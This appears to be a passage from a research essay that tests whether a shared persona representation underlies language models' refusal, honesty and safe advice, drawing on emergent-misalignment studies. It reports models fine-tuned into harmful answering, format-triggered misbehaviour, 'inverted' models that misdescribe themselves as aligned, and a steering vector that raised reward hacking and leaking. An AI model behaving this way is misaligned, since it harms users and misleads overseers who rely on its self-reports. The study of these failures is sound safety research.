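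Consequentialist training made the model more utilitarian and less inclined toward fixed duties, and duty-based training had the opposite effect. The other two cases are less informative, because the model already agreed with virtue ethics before training and the subordinate copies hedged a lot. The result is fairly good evidence that narrow safety training can teach an outlook as well as a list of things to refuse. However, the rewritten answers probably gave each theory's reasons in its own vocabulary, and a model could learn to endorse sentences in that vocabulary without acting on them.

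In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is an assessment in a post about research priorities, not an experimental result. It is compatible with the successes above because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and reported which worked best, and some of those they rejected had generalized poorly. If one easily adjusted representation controlled safe behavior, poor generalization should be rare. A persona could still control safe behavior if most training doesn't change the persona, but then its existence gives developers less reason to expect safe behavior in untested cases.

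### When the format changes

A prompt's format can matter as much as its topic. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the models the usual questions, which are unrelated to programming, with and without an instruction to format the answer like code.

| Model | Insecure code in training data | Misaligned answers, ordinary format | Misaligned answers, code-like format |
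|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Testing only the ordinary format would have missed the spread of the misbehavior. Further training on good conversations reduced the misbehavior but didn't eliminate it. After 10,000 of these conversations, a GPT-4o model previously fine-tuned only on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers in the ordinary format, but 0.41% of its answers in the code-like format were still misaligned.

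These models have what Dubiński and colleagues call conditional personas. A general persona representation could still explain them if one representation encodes whichever character is active and the format determines which character that is. In that case, a persona direction from ordinary chat should also control misbehavior in the code-like format. The results for individual questions are harder to explain this way. As the share of insecure code rose, the overall rate of misaligned answers rose too, but on some questions the rate peaked at a middling share and then fell. This pattern held across six training runs. If one bad persona had only grown stronger, the rate should have moved in the same direction on every question. The training may have changed the kind of bad character as well as its strength, or different questions may depend on different mechanisms.

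Li and colleagues found that changing the format of their training datasets while keeping the content the same changed the amount of misalignment.

Something similar happens without any fine-tuning. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment that put the same bad financial advice into a model's context in eight forms and then asked 64 questions. These are six of them:

| Form of the bad advice | Misaligned answers |
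|---|---|
| Questions and answers, as examples | 37.5% |
| Questions and answers, labeled as negative examples | 0.0% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to imitate it | 52.3% |
| Neutral documents | 0.0% |
| The same documents, with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0% |

Reading harmful content was not enough to make the model misbehave. The results fit a persona explanation, in which the advice matters only when the model treats it as evidence of which persona it should adopt. They would also fit a model that was just good at inferring the task from the text, and this explanation accounts for the large effect of an explicit instruction at least as well.

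### How transfer results can mislead

Test questions often resemble the training data more than their topics suggest. In both medical and DIY advice, a person describes a problem and asks what to do, and the bad answer plays down a risk. A model that has only learned to play down risks will seem to have changed its character. The opposite error is also possible, as the fine-tuned GPT-4o shows, because a test too unlike the training data can miss a real change.

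A judge's scores can also depend on tone. For medical advice, Mukherjee and colleagues used a judge whose instructions described safe answers as cautious and told it to mark an answer unsafe if it left out necessary caution for groups such as children. The unsafe training answers were short and confident, so a model that had learned only to sound confident would probably score as less safe on every topic.

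The paper's own evaluation classified 25.4% of about half a million answers as unsafe, while a stricter definition of misalignment from the original work on insecure code classified 4.3% of them that way. The slopes were similar under both, so the linear relationship doesn't depend on which judge is used, though the size of the effect largely does. Between models trained on good and bad medical advice, the gap in unsafe DIY advice was 34 to 96 points on the paper's evaluation and never more than 10 on the stricter one.

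Training may also have already covered the "new" task. Developers train chat models on refusal, honesty and careful advice in many settings, so good behavior across those settings could come from direct training instead of transfer. Del Pinal and colleagues largely avoided this problem by starting from a model with no safety training. However, they filtered only weapons content out of the harassment data and only misinformation out of the data on illegal acts. The examples about illegal acts could still have touched on cybercrime, which the general safety test includes, so the results on the filtered categories are more convincing than the general score. To address a related concern, Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pre-training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios.

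### A cleaner test

A better experiment would teach a helpful-only model one safe behavior in one format, such as admitting errors in short chats about history. The training data would contain no refusals, medical advice or tool use. A control copy would train on the same questions, with answers that have the same careful tone but never admit an error. If the control improves on the other safety tests as much as the main copy does, tone explains the transfer.

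Researchers would then test refusal, honesty and harmless advice separately in code, structured output, long conversations and tool use. The tests should use new wording as well as a new subject. For example, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for emergent misalignment, includes a multiple-choice mode that uses five prompt templates for training and a sixth with a different structure for testing. It also randomizes the order and lettering of the options, so a model can't score well by preferring a letter.

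Scores should depend on what the model did. In a tool-use task, a program can check whether the model took the harmful action and whether its final report matches the logged tool outputs. For advice, another model could first rewrite all the answers in one plain style, and a judge could then look for specific content, such as advice to get help for chest pain. Each format also needs a test of ordinary skill, because a model that handles tools badly may misreport its results without being dishonest.

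Even then, separate mechanisms trained by the same updates could produce a clean transfer result. Changing the training data would help distinguish this explanation from a shared persona. In the example with unconnected mechanisms, the slope of 0.6 reflected how strongly that dataset acted on each mechanism, and another dataset would probably act on them in different proportions. If a single persona drives both behaviors, the slope should stay the same across datasets, because it should depend only on how each behavior responds to the persona.

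Existing runs from Mukherjee and colleagues would allow a first check. They trained some models on medical advice and others on extreme sports, then tested both groups on cooking and DIY. If one persona is responsible, both groups should fall on the same line when unsafe cooking advice is plotted against unsafe DIY advice. Two clearly different lines would mean at least two things had changed.

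## Agreement between behavior and self-description

If one persona representation drives a model's behavior, it should also affect how the model describes its own character, tendencies and outputs. An intervention that makes the model give reckless advice should then also make it more likely to describe itself as reckless, and undoing the intervention should reverse both changes. If behavior and self-description depend on separate mechanisms, some interventions should change one without changing the other.

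Lu and colleagues steered models along the Assistant Axis, which changed both how the models identified themselves and how often they gave harmful answers. But the two tests used different prompts, so the results don't show that behavior and self-description change together.

They also steered two base models, which had no post-training, while the models completed phrases such as "My job is to". When steered toward the Assistant, the models wrote more completions in the voice of therapists and consultants and fewer in the voice of speakers with a religious purpose. The link between this axis and self-description therefore can't come entirely from post-training, where developers teach a model what to say about itself.

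### Models that describe what they learned

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed a behavior, such as choosing risky lotteries over safe ones, without naming it. The models could then describe the behavior, an ability known as behavioral self-awareness. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model that was trained on insecure code and can state "The code I write is insecure".

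Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that produces this ability. They used risky choices, insecure code and a game in which the model tries to make the other player say a secret word. For each task, they trained a very small LoRA adapter in one layer, then replaced it with a single steering vector. The table gives the share of answers that counted as self-aware:

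| Task | Adapter in one layer | Vector extracted from the adapter | Vector trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 85% | 76% | 87% |
| Word game ("ring") | 66% | 64% | 66% |
| Word game ("spring") | 56% | 53% | 61% |

The vectors in the last column were trained only to make the model produce the behavior, yet they also changed how the model described itself, as we would expect if the two had a common cause. However, a vector that promotes risky choices might just make the idea of risk more prominent, so that "risk" becomes a more likely answer to any question that offers it. One control would be to ask the steered model whether a typical accountant prefers risk or safety. If that answer changes as much as the model's answers about itself, the vector's effect isn't specific to self-description.

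The vectors for risky choices and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, with cosines between −0.27 and 0.19. Vectors from one task produced self-aware answers about the other only 10% to 22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that self-awareness is specific to each domain. This is evidence against one general representation behind all self-description, but weaker evidence against personas, since a character can like gambling and still write careful code.

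Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether self-ratings follow a model into misalignment and back. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code. They scored the worst of ten answers to each of 320 provocative questions, and asked the models to rate themselves in four formats. Averaged over the three sizes, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), the scores were:

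| Training data | Stage | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Misaligned | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Trivia | Realigned | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code | Misaligned | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Code | Realigned | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, including the three originals, harmfulness and self-rating had a rank correlation of 0.79. Harmfulness correlated more strongly (0.90) with the models' stated intentions, which were choices between good and bad options in hypothetical scenarios.

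The models' self-ratings and behavior moved in the same direction, but by different amounts. Realignment cut the trivia models' self-rated harmfulness by 77% but the harmfulness of their answers by only 39%. Part of this gap is probably due to scoring each question by the worst of ten answers, since one bad answer is enough to keep the score high. But we would also expect this gap if training repaired the models' self-description more easily than their behavior.

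### Coherent and inverted personas

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found much larger disagreements in a later experiment, reported in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow datasets, then asked each copy 350 questions, ten times each, about stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive topics. They also showed each copy descriptions of a clearly aligned AI system and a clearly misaligned one, and asked which it resembled more.

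The copies trained on risky financial advice, extreme sports and bad medical advice chose the misaligned description in 96% to 100% of trials. For 87% to 93% of the questions, at least one of their ten answers was harmful. Weckauff and colleagues call these copies coherent personas. The inverted personas are the copies trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice. They chose the *aligned* description every time, although they gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

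Counting the worst of ten answers makes the insecure-code model look more contradictory than it may be. If every question has the same chance p of a harmful answer, the share with at least one in ten is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

which reaches 65% when p is only about 10%. A model that answers harmlessly nine times out of ten isn't badly wrong to call itself aligned. If p varies between questions, the average must be higher than 10%, but it could still be low. The security and legal models are harder to excuse, because the same calculation gives them at least 30% and 22%, compared with roughly 20% for the coherent personas. They seem about as harmful as the models that call themselves misaligned.

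A second task showed each model its own answer to a question beside an answer of similar length and style written by the original Qwen. One answer was harmful and the other harmless, and the model had to choose the one it would be more likely to give. The coherent personas chose their own answer 99%, 93% and 88% of the time when it was harmful, but no more often than chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code model chose its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless and only 14% of the time when it was harmful. The security and legal models showed the same pattern as the insecure-code model.

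Initial tests on Llama 3.1 70B found the same split in a weaker form:

| Training data | Chose misaligned description | Claimed own harmful answers | Claimed own harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky finance | 95% | 90% | 59% |
| Extreme sports | 81% | 81% | 59% |
| Bad medical advice | 76% | 67% | 57% |
| Insecure code | 1% | 25% | 88% |
| Security advice | 10% | 30% | 71% |
| Legal advice | 14% | 41% | 65% |

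Weckauff and colleagues take the agreement between the two tasks as a sign of genuine self-report. But a model could produce the inverted pattern by always choosing the nicer option, without recognizing its own writing. The second task is therefore closer to a repeat of the first than to independent confirmation.

The inversion was also incomplete. When the models rated themselves from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the inverted personas in Qwen scored 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. Their self-descriptions had moved toward misalignment, but the forced choice between two extreme descriptions did not reveal this shift.

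To look for a cause, Weckauff and colleagues computed two directions in each model. One separates activations during harmful answers from those during harmless answers, and the other separates self-ratings as misaligned from self-ratings as aligned. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in every model. A classifier trained on either distinction did not reliably predict the other.

One proposed explanation for how a model can behave badly yet describe itself well is that it encodes behavior and self-description independently. However, the directions for the two were also perpendicular in the coherent personas, whose behavior and self-description agree, so independent encoding can't be what distinguishes these personas from the others. The contrasts used to find the directions also come from very different tasks, and the self-rating direction may encode little more than which answer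 the model was about to give.

The harmful-behavior direction in the bad-medical model, which has a coherent persona, had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.72 with those in the legal and security models. If the harmful behavior has a similar source in all three models, they probably differ in how they produce self-descriptions. Steering the original model along one of these directions and then asking it to describe itself would test this.

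### Persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that emergent misalignment can weaken a model's ability to represent any character, as well as replace a good character with a bad one. They use "persona model" for the machinery that represents characters and keeps them distinct, and "collapse" for its deterioration.

They fine-tuned four models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. Each model then played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan flora, and rated 30 moral statements from 0 to 5, ten times each. Let μ be a character's average rating of a statement and σ the standard deviation of its repeated ratings. Then:

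susceptibility S = standard deviation of μ across characters, averaged over statements

robustness R = 1 / (average σ over characters and statements)

High susceptibility means the characters' average answers are far apart, and high robustness means each character answers consistently. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the overall distribution of ratings moved from that of the original models.

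| Measure | Insecure code | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of 0 or 5 in GPT-4o (originally 19%) | 73% | 48% |
| Average divergence from original models | 2.03 bits | 0.57 bits |
| Average change in robustness | −75% | −60% |
| Change in susceptibility, GPT-4o, personality questionnaire | +88% | +1% |

Susceptibility on the moral questionnaire rose by 70% on average after training on insecure code. General knowledge didn't measurably decline in any of the four models. GPT-4o also returned the correct number from a simple table every time, so it could still follow the answer format. In two Qwen models, training on bad medical, financial and sports advice produced smaller increases in susceptibility, while training on good medical advice slightly lowered it.

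The secure-code control shows that much of the lost robustness comes from fine-tuning in general. The rise in susceptibility is also an odd sign of collapse, because it means the characters' average answers moved further apart. Costa and Vicente attribute the rise to cruder, all-or-nothing characters, but a habit of giving extreme ratings would have similar effects. The table lookup can't rule out such a habit because the task didn't involve giving opinions.

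Their internal measurement avoids the rating scale. They gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 character descriptions, recorded an activation for each, and computed the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the variance along one principal direction. Four equal variances give a PR of 4, while variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.7, so a low PR means the characters differ along fewer effective directions. At the last layer, PR was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code model than in the original, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the control's. A uniform shift of every character toward evil would leave PR unchanged, so it can't fully explain this result. But averaged across all 94 layers, the drop was only half a percentage point larger than the control's, and each condition had one training run.

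Costa and Vicente also compared the misaligned models' own answers with those the original models gave when playing eight villains. The villains gave low ratings to care and fairness, while the insecure-code models kept those ratings high and raised most of the others. This pattern fits the inverted persona that Weckauff and colleagues found for insecure code, but it could also reflect a tendency to agree with everything. *ActTraitBench* (2026) notes that language models often affirm questionnaire items that contradict each other.

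In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also describe misalignment as a destabilized character. They asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times and grouped similar answers. Most misaligned models gave many different kinds of answer and often failed to name their real developer. After misalignment training, nearly every model was also only about as accurate as chance at picking out its own article summaries. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code still said who it was, but it could no longer recognize its summaries.

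Researchers also tested the link in the other direction, by training self-description and measuring conduct. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on self-descriptions written by a misaligned copy made it at least as misaligned as training on the original bad dataset did. Training models on random labels in the summary task made later misalignment worse. These results are some of the better evidence that conduct and self-description share a cause, though the misaligned copy's self-descriptions may also have contained other bad content.

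Training a misaligned GPT-4.1 to recognize its own summaries cut its average misalignment score from 0.49 to below 0.1, but so did training it on correct medical advice or general knowledge. When the training came before the bad data, recognition training was the only one of four kinds that lowered all four misalignment measures in GPT-4.1.

If collapse is real, refusal, honesty and harmless advice could fail together because the model no longer maintains the assistant's character. That would come closer to showing that a good persona sustains safe behavior than the "toxic persona" experiments do. To test this, researchers would need to protect the mechanisms behind the persona during harmful fine-tuning and check whether safe behavior survives. Costa and Vicente propose a similar experiment: training a model on harmful data while keeping the character of its answers close to the original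 model's.

### Personality questionnaires and conduct

Studies of ordinary chat models mostly find that questionnaire answers predict behavior poorly. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared 12 models' scores on human personality questionnaires with their behavior in tasks on risk, bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in humans, close to the 50% expected by chance.

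Prompting models to be agreeable strongly changed their self-rated agreeableness (a regression coefficient of 3.95) but not their sycophancy (0.03). This apparent failure of the persona prediction may not be a real one, because the expected link between agreeableness and sycophancy comes from human psychology, and a model could play a warm character who doesn't change its mind about moral dilemmas.

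Questions about specific behaviors predict a model's behavior better than questions about broad personality traits. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about specific behaviors and then tested those behaviors. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the models' answers correlated with their behavior at 0.40 on average across risk, sycophancy and honesty, similar to the correlation in humans. Broad personality traits predicted almost nothing about how the models behaved.

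Kocielnik and colleagues then put the questions and the task in separate conversations. The correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy, but only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, which they measured by how well models judged their own confidence. The earlier agreement on sycophancy therefore came from the model having its own answers in the same conversation, while both honesty measures may reflect something stable in the model. When they pooled all the tasks, only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation across conversations. Giving the models detailed characters to play made their self-descriptions more stable but did not make their behavior match those descriptions.

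Models' self-ratings matched their behavior poorly even on a questionnaire designed for language models, which addresses the concern that human questionnaires may ask about the wrong traits. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about tendencies such as excessive refusal and unrequested disclaimers. The models answered consistently, but their self-ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with human ratings of their behavior. Human raters and AI judges agreed with each other much better (0.51). For guardedness, the trait closest to refusal, the correlation between self-ratings and human ratings was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

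Contreras suggests that post-training shapes how a model describes itself without making its conduct match that description. The guardedness result, which comes from 25 models, is also compatible with a weak positive correlation. More importantly, differences between models are only indirect evidence about a persona. Even if two models use the word "cautious" differently, changing the persona within each model could still change its conduct and self-description together.

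### How agreement can mislead

A model can describe itself accurately without using information about its internal state. Weckauff and colleagues call this persona-consistent responding. A model playing a malicious assistant can say it is malicious because that is what such a character would say, just as an actor playing Iago can describe Iago's motives without examining their own. The persona account predicts this, but it means a confession is part of the character's behavior and gives no more direct evidence about the mechanism than a refusal does.

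Models sometimes seem able to introspect. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Binder and colleagues found that models predict their own behavior better than other models do, even when the other models are trained on records of that behavior. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey injected a concept into a model's activations. The model reported the concept about 20% of the time, with no false reports in the control runs. Neither result shows that a model introspects when it says whether it is honest.

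Training can also teach the self-description separately from the behavior. Developers train assistants both to behave honestly and to say that they are honest, so the two can agree even if they share no mechanism inside the model. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* trains an additional adapter to describe a model's behavior, so an accurate description and the behavior can come from different components.

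Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, and then on bad advice. Compared with training on bad advice alone, this raised the model's self-rated misalignment but hardly changed how often it gave harmful answers.

### When disagreement leaves a persona standing

Disagreement between behavior and self-description is also inconclusive, because some characters misdescribe themselves. A con artist claims to be honest, and a bigot may sincerely believe they are fair. The inverted personas could be characters like these, with one persona producing both the harmful answers and the flattering self-description.

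This reply is testable only if defenders of the persona account say in advance what else such a character would do.

If inverted models have a deceptive character, they should lie about other things when lying helps them. They should therefore do worse than equally harmful coherent models on checkable questions unrelated to their character, such as whether they completed a task. They should also understate the harmfulness of their own answers more. Weckauff and colleagues tested something close to this second prediction by asking each model to predict how harmful a judge would rate its answers. Both groups predicted scores that were too high for harmless answers and too low for harmful ones, with no notable difference between the groups. This is weak evidence against deception, because the models could have made the same errors by guessing near the middle of the scale.

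A self-deceived character should judge others' conduct correctly and excuse its own. If researchers show it the same harmful answer twice, once labeled as its own and once as another system's, it should rate the answer as less harmful when it believes the answer is its own.

Steering would give a stronger test of whether an inverted model is lying about its character. Researchers could find a direction that makes the model more truthful on unrelated factual questions, steer with it, and ask the model again to choose between the two descriptions. If the model has been lying, it should now choose the misaligned description at least some of the time, while still giving harmful answers. If it answers the factual questions more truthfully but still calls itself aligned, and rates its own answers no more leniently than another system's, both versions of the reply fail. The best explanation would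 then be that separate mechanisms produce its conduct and its self-description.

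## Combining the tests

A model whose safe behaviors run through separate mechanisms can pass most of the tests described so far, so researchers will want to run several tests on the same model and combine the results. This helps only if models that fit the rival explanations would fail some of those tests.

### What each explanation predicts

The table lists predictions for an experiment that edits one candidate persona direction and scores refusal, honesty and harmless advice. The upstream trigger is the model's recognition of danger. Predictions in bold differ from those for a shared persona.

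| Test | Shared persona | Separate mechanisms | Shared upstream trigger | Shared output style | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | All three change, and reverse when the sign does | Same, if the direction combines them | Same, if the direction encodes danger | Same, for scores that depend on wording | **All three get worse with either sign** |
| Removal | All three weaken | Same, if the direction combines them | Same, if the direction encodes danger | Same, for scores that depend on wording | **Unrelated abilities weaken too** |
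| Restoring the coordinate in a harmful context | All three recover | Same, if the direction combines them | **No recovery, unless the direction encodes danger** | **Wording recovers, actions don't** | **No recovery** |
| Search for selective edits | No double dissociation at or before the persona | **Double dissociation** | Same, at or before the trigger | **Wording and actions come apart** | No clear prediction |
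| New languages | All three transfer | Same, if languages share the mechanisms | Same | Same | **Effects depend on how easily each language breaks down** |
| New tasks | All three transfer, even to harmless tasks | Same, if training covered those tasks | **Removal leaves honesty in harmless tasks unchanged** | **Logged actions don't change** | **Ordinary skills weaken too** |
| Self-description | Changes with conduct | **Some edits change only one of them** | **Removal has no effect on harmless questions** | **Tone changes, content doesn't** | **Becomes incoherent** |

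The predictions of the separate-mechanisms account differ from those of the persona account in only two rows. In the last row, a defender of the persona account can explain a contrary result by saying that the character is lying about itself. The search for selective edits therefore provides most of the evidence for or against separate mechanisms.

The other tests are better at ruling out the remaining explanations. For example, if removing the direction makes a model less willing to admit an arithmetic mistake, the cause is probably not a weaker ability to recognize danger, because nothing in the conversation is dangerous. Style is harder to separate from persona. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) identified just three attention heads that govern both, so an edit aimed at one could easily change the other. Scoring what the model did rather than how it sounded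 reduces this problem.

### Why several passes may add little

Suppose each of four tests passes with probability 0.9 if there is a shared persona and 0.3 if the mechanisms are separate. These numbers are invented. If the tests are independent, four passes favor the persona by

0.9⁴ / 0.3⁴ = 0.6561 / 0.0081 = 81 to 1

Someone who began by thinking separate mechanisms four times as likely would now favor the persona by about 20 to 1.

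Now suppose that all four tests use a direction from the same contrast, and that the contrast may be contaminated. If the mechanisms are separate, there is a 0.2 probability that this flaw makes all four tests pass together. Otherwise each passes independently with probability q. To keep each test's overall pass rate at 0.3,

0.2 + 0.8q = 0.3, so q = 0.125

The probability of four passes under separate mechanisms is then

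0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁴ ≈ 0.2002

and the ratio falls to 0.6561 / 0.2002, or about 3.3 to 1. The person who began at four to one against the persona would still think it slightly less likely than not.

A single pass already favors the persona by 3 to 1, so the other three tests have added almost nothing. Passing a fifth test with the same weakness would even lower the ratio slightly, to about 2.95 to 1, because a real persona could fail the test, while a flawed contrast would always produce a pass. Checking the contrast would help far more, because if the researchers could be sure it didn't have the flaw, the same four passes would favor the persona by about 2,700 to 1.

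These ratios also compare only two explanations. If a shared trigger explained the behavior and the model had a 0.8 probability of passing each test, it would pass all four 41% of the time. Even four independent passes would then favor the persona explanation over the shared trigger by only 1.6 to 1.

Contaminated contrasts do occur. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* describes a vector extracted from Qwen3.6-27B using 270 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said a script would check the answer, and the other said a human would evaluate it. Steering toward the script made the model more violent in some simulated scenarios, less truthful, and more Machiavellian in its answers to personality questions, but had no clear effect on refusals. The researchers interpret this as a broad shift in persona.

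A reader pointed out that the prompts varied both who judges the answer and whether the judge rewards correctness or overall quality at the same time. The reader extracted a direction for each, removed the overlap between them, and steered with what was left. The table shows the change from mild steering away from the script to mild steering toward it. Reward hacking means exploiting the way a task is graded.

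| Steering vector | Leaking information in a simulated workplace | Reward-hacking score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% to 88% | 13 to 23 |
| Who judges | 72% to 72% | 12 to 23 |
| What the judge rewards | 50% to 92% | 18 to 15 |
| Random, equal size | 78% to 62% | 18 to 17 |

The original vector seems to have changed leaking and reward hacking through different components, much as the summed direction did in the toy model, so the two changes don't count as two confirmations of one persona. The split is clearer in reward hacking. The leaking result is noisy, since one random vector moved the leaking rate by 16 points.

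Tests can also share a flaw in the training data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, but that differences in response length largely explained the recovery. Any other test run on the same data could have the same problem.

Controls can also overlap. Nadaf trained a model on bad advice from four domains and compared its shift toward misaligned answers with two baselines, the sum of four single-domain updates and a mixture of harmless data. The shift exceeded the baselines by similar amounts, 12.6 and 13.0, but the baselines were themselves almost equal (115.6 and 115.2), so Nadaf treats their agreement as a single check. Failures can also be dependent. Nadaf's three unsuccessful weight edits all used the same method to translate the persona subspace into weights, so they are weaker evidence than three unrelated failures.

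### When mediators affect each other

The mediation test has a further complication, because the persona and its rivals may influence one another. Suppose a role-play lowers refusals by 60 percentage points, made up as follows:

- 20 points because the model recognizes danger less well
- 20 points because the role-play changes the persona directly
- 20 points because poorer recognition of danger weakens the persona

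Restoring the model's recognition of danger, while letting the persona representation change in response, recovers 40 of the 60 points lost. Restoring only the persona representation also recovers 40, and restoring both recovers all 60. Each variable seems to mediate 67% of the loss. These shares add up to 133% because each includes the 20 points that pass through both variables.

In a network, researchers can separate these paths by restoring recognition of danger while holding the persona at its role-play value, which recovers only 20 points. This separation is straightforward if recognition of danger comes before the persona. If the persona also affects how later layers recognize danger, the influence runs both ways, and each variable's share depends on the layers where researchers intervene, although the joint effect doesn't have this ambiguity.

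The problem is worse when researchers can only observe the mediators, as in most medical studies. To estimate the persona's share, they would have to adjust for recognition of danger, since it affects both the persona and refusals. But the role-play also changes recognition of danger, so ordinary adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure. Treating the two mediators as one block avoids this, as long as the role-play doesn't change some third variable that affects both the block and refusals. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2014) calls splitting an effect into separate paths much more ambitious than analyzing the mediators as a block.

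Even the combined effect through a block of mediators can be hard to estimate from observational data. *Semaglutide and cardiovascular risk reduction* examined how much of a weight-loss drug's protection against serious cardiovascular events came through various risk factors. Body weight and waist circumference together accounted for an estimated 12.3%, less than either did alone, and the 95% confidence interval was −42.6% to 92.6%.

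For a language model, it is therefore useful to report how much safe behavior returns after restoring the persona alone, recognition of danger alone, and both together. If restoring both brings back all of the safe behavior, but restoring the persona adds nothing once recognition of danger is back to normal, the result supports a shared trigger.

### An ordered protocol

The order of the tests matters because an early flaw can produce a pass at every later step.

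1. **Fix the direction and the thresholds.** Extract the candidate from questions about character that have nothing to do with safety, and confirm on new prompts that it changes the character. A second candidate, from a differently worded contrast, makes it less likely that one flaw passes every test. Choose the layers, strengths and pass marks before scoring any safe behavior. For example, the mark could be that restoring the coordinate recovers at least half of the loss in each behavior. The marks have to hold when a result is close: *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) required a 10% gain in advance and counted 9.6% as a failure. If directions that reliably change the character have no effect on safe behavior, that counts against the persona.

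2. **Extract a separate direction for each behavior.** Use examples in which only that behavior varies, at a layer no later than the candidate's. Confirm that each direction changes its own behavior, since one that does nothing will look selective. Then steer with each and score all three behaviors. It counts against the persona if the refusal direction changes only refusal and the honesty direction changes only honesty.

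3. **Apply matched controls.** Repeat the edits with many random directions of equal size, and with real directions for style and recognition of danger. If the controls change the same behaviors by similar amounts, the candidate has no special claim to be a persona.

4. **Measure the share that passes through the candidate.** Restore its coordinate during a harmful role-play, then restore recognition of danger, then both. Copy the whole state as a reference point. A large recovery for harmless advice and almost none for honesty counts against a common cause, especially if copying the whole state restores honesty.

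5. **Search for selective directions.** Look at or before the candidate's layer, and test whatever turns up on new prompts. The strongest evidence against the persona would be one edit that stops refusals but leaves honesty intact and another that does the reverse, with general ability unchanged in both cases.

6. **Repeat in new languages and tasks.** Keep the settings from the first step, apart from adjusting strength so that the text stays coherent. It counts against the persona if the direction still controls refusals but no longer affects honesty, in a setting where the model is competent and honesty has room to change. Results from one model may not hold in another. After training on extreme sports, the slope that Mukherjee and colleagues measured for unsafe medical advice was 0.16 in OLMo-3 and between 0.39 and 0.66 in the other four models.

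7. **Compare self-description.** Ask the edited model about its character, tendencies and outputs. If its conduct changes but its self-description doesn't, test the specific predictions for a lying or self-deceived character. If those fail too, the result counts against the persona.

In the second step, the angles between directions are a poor substitute for steering. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), five trait vectors all mainly changed how readily a model acted without consulting the user, even though two of them, for risk calibration and eagerness to use tools, were nearly perpendicular (a cosine of −0.017). *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports vectors that pointed in partly similar directions (cosines of 0.30 to 0.64) in a model where steering had no effect on behavior.

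Researchers who change the candidate direction after a failure should start again with new prompts. Otherwise they are selecting whichever one happens to pass, and the pass rates in the calculation no longer apply.

### Testing the tests

The protocol would be easier to trust if it gave the right answer on models whose mechanisms researchers already knew. They could build one group of models whose refusal, honesty and careful advice all come from a single character, and another that behaves just as safely but follows a separate rule for each behavior. People who didn't know which group was which would then run the protocol on both.

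Training data alone doesn't guarantee that a model learns the intended mechanism. A model trained on separate rules might still represent them as one character, and one trained on stories about a character might learn a list of habits. The training method also matters. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. With LoRA, the model's activations moved toward the misalignment persona, and 3.4% of its answers were misaligned. When all the weights were updated, the activations moved slightly away from that persona, and only 0.3% of answers were misaligned.

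*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes two ways to get more certainty. One compiles a small program directly into a network's weights. The other, interchange intervention training, makes an internal state play a role chosen in advance. In the single-character models, copying one state from a safe run to an unsafe one would have to restore all three behaviors. The separate-rules models would have three states, and copying each would restore only one behavior.

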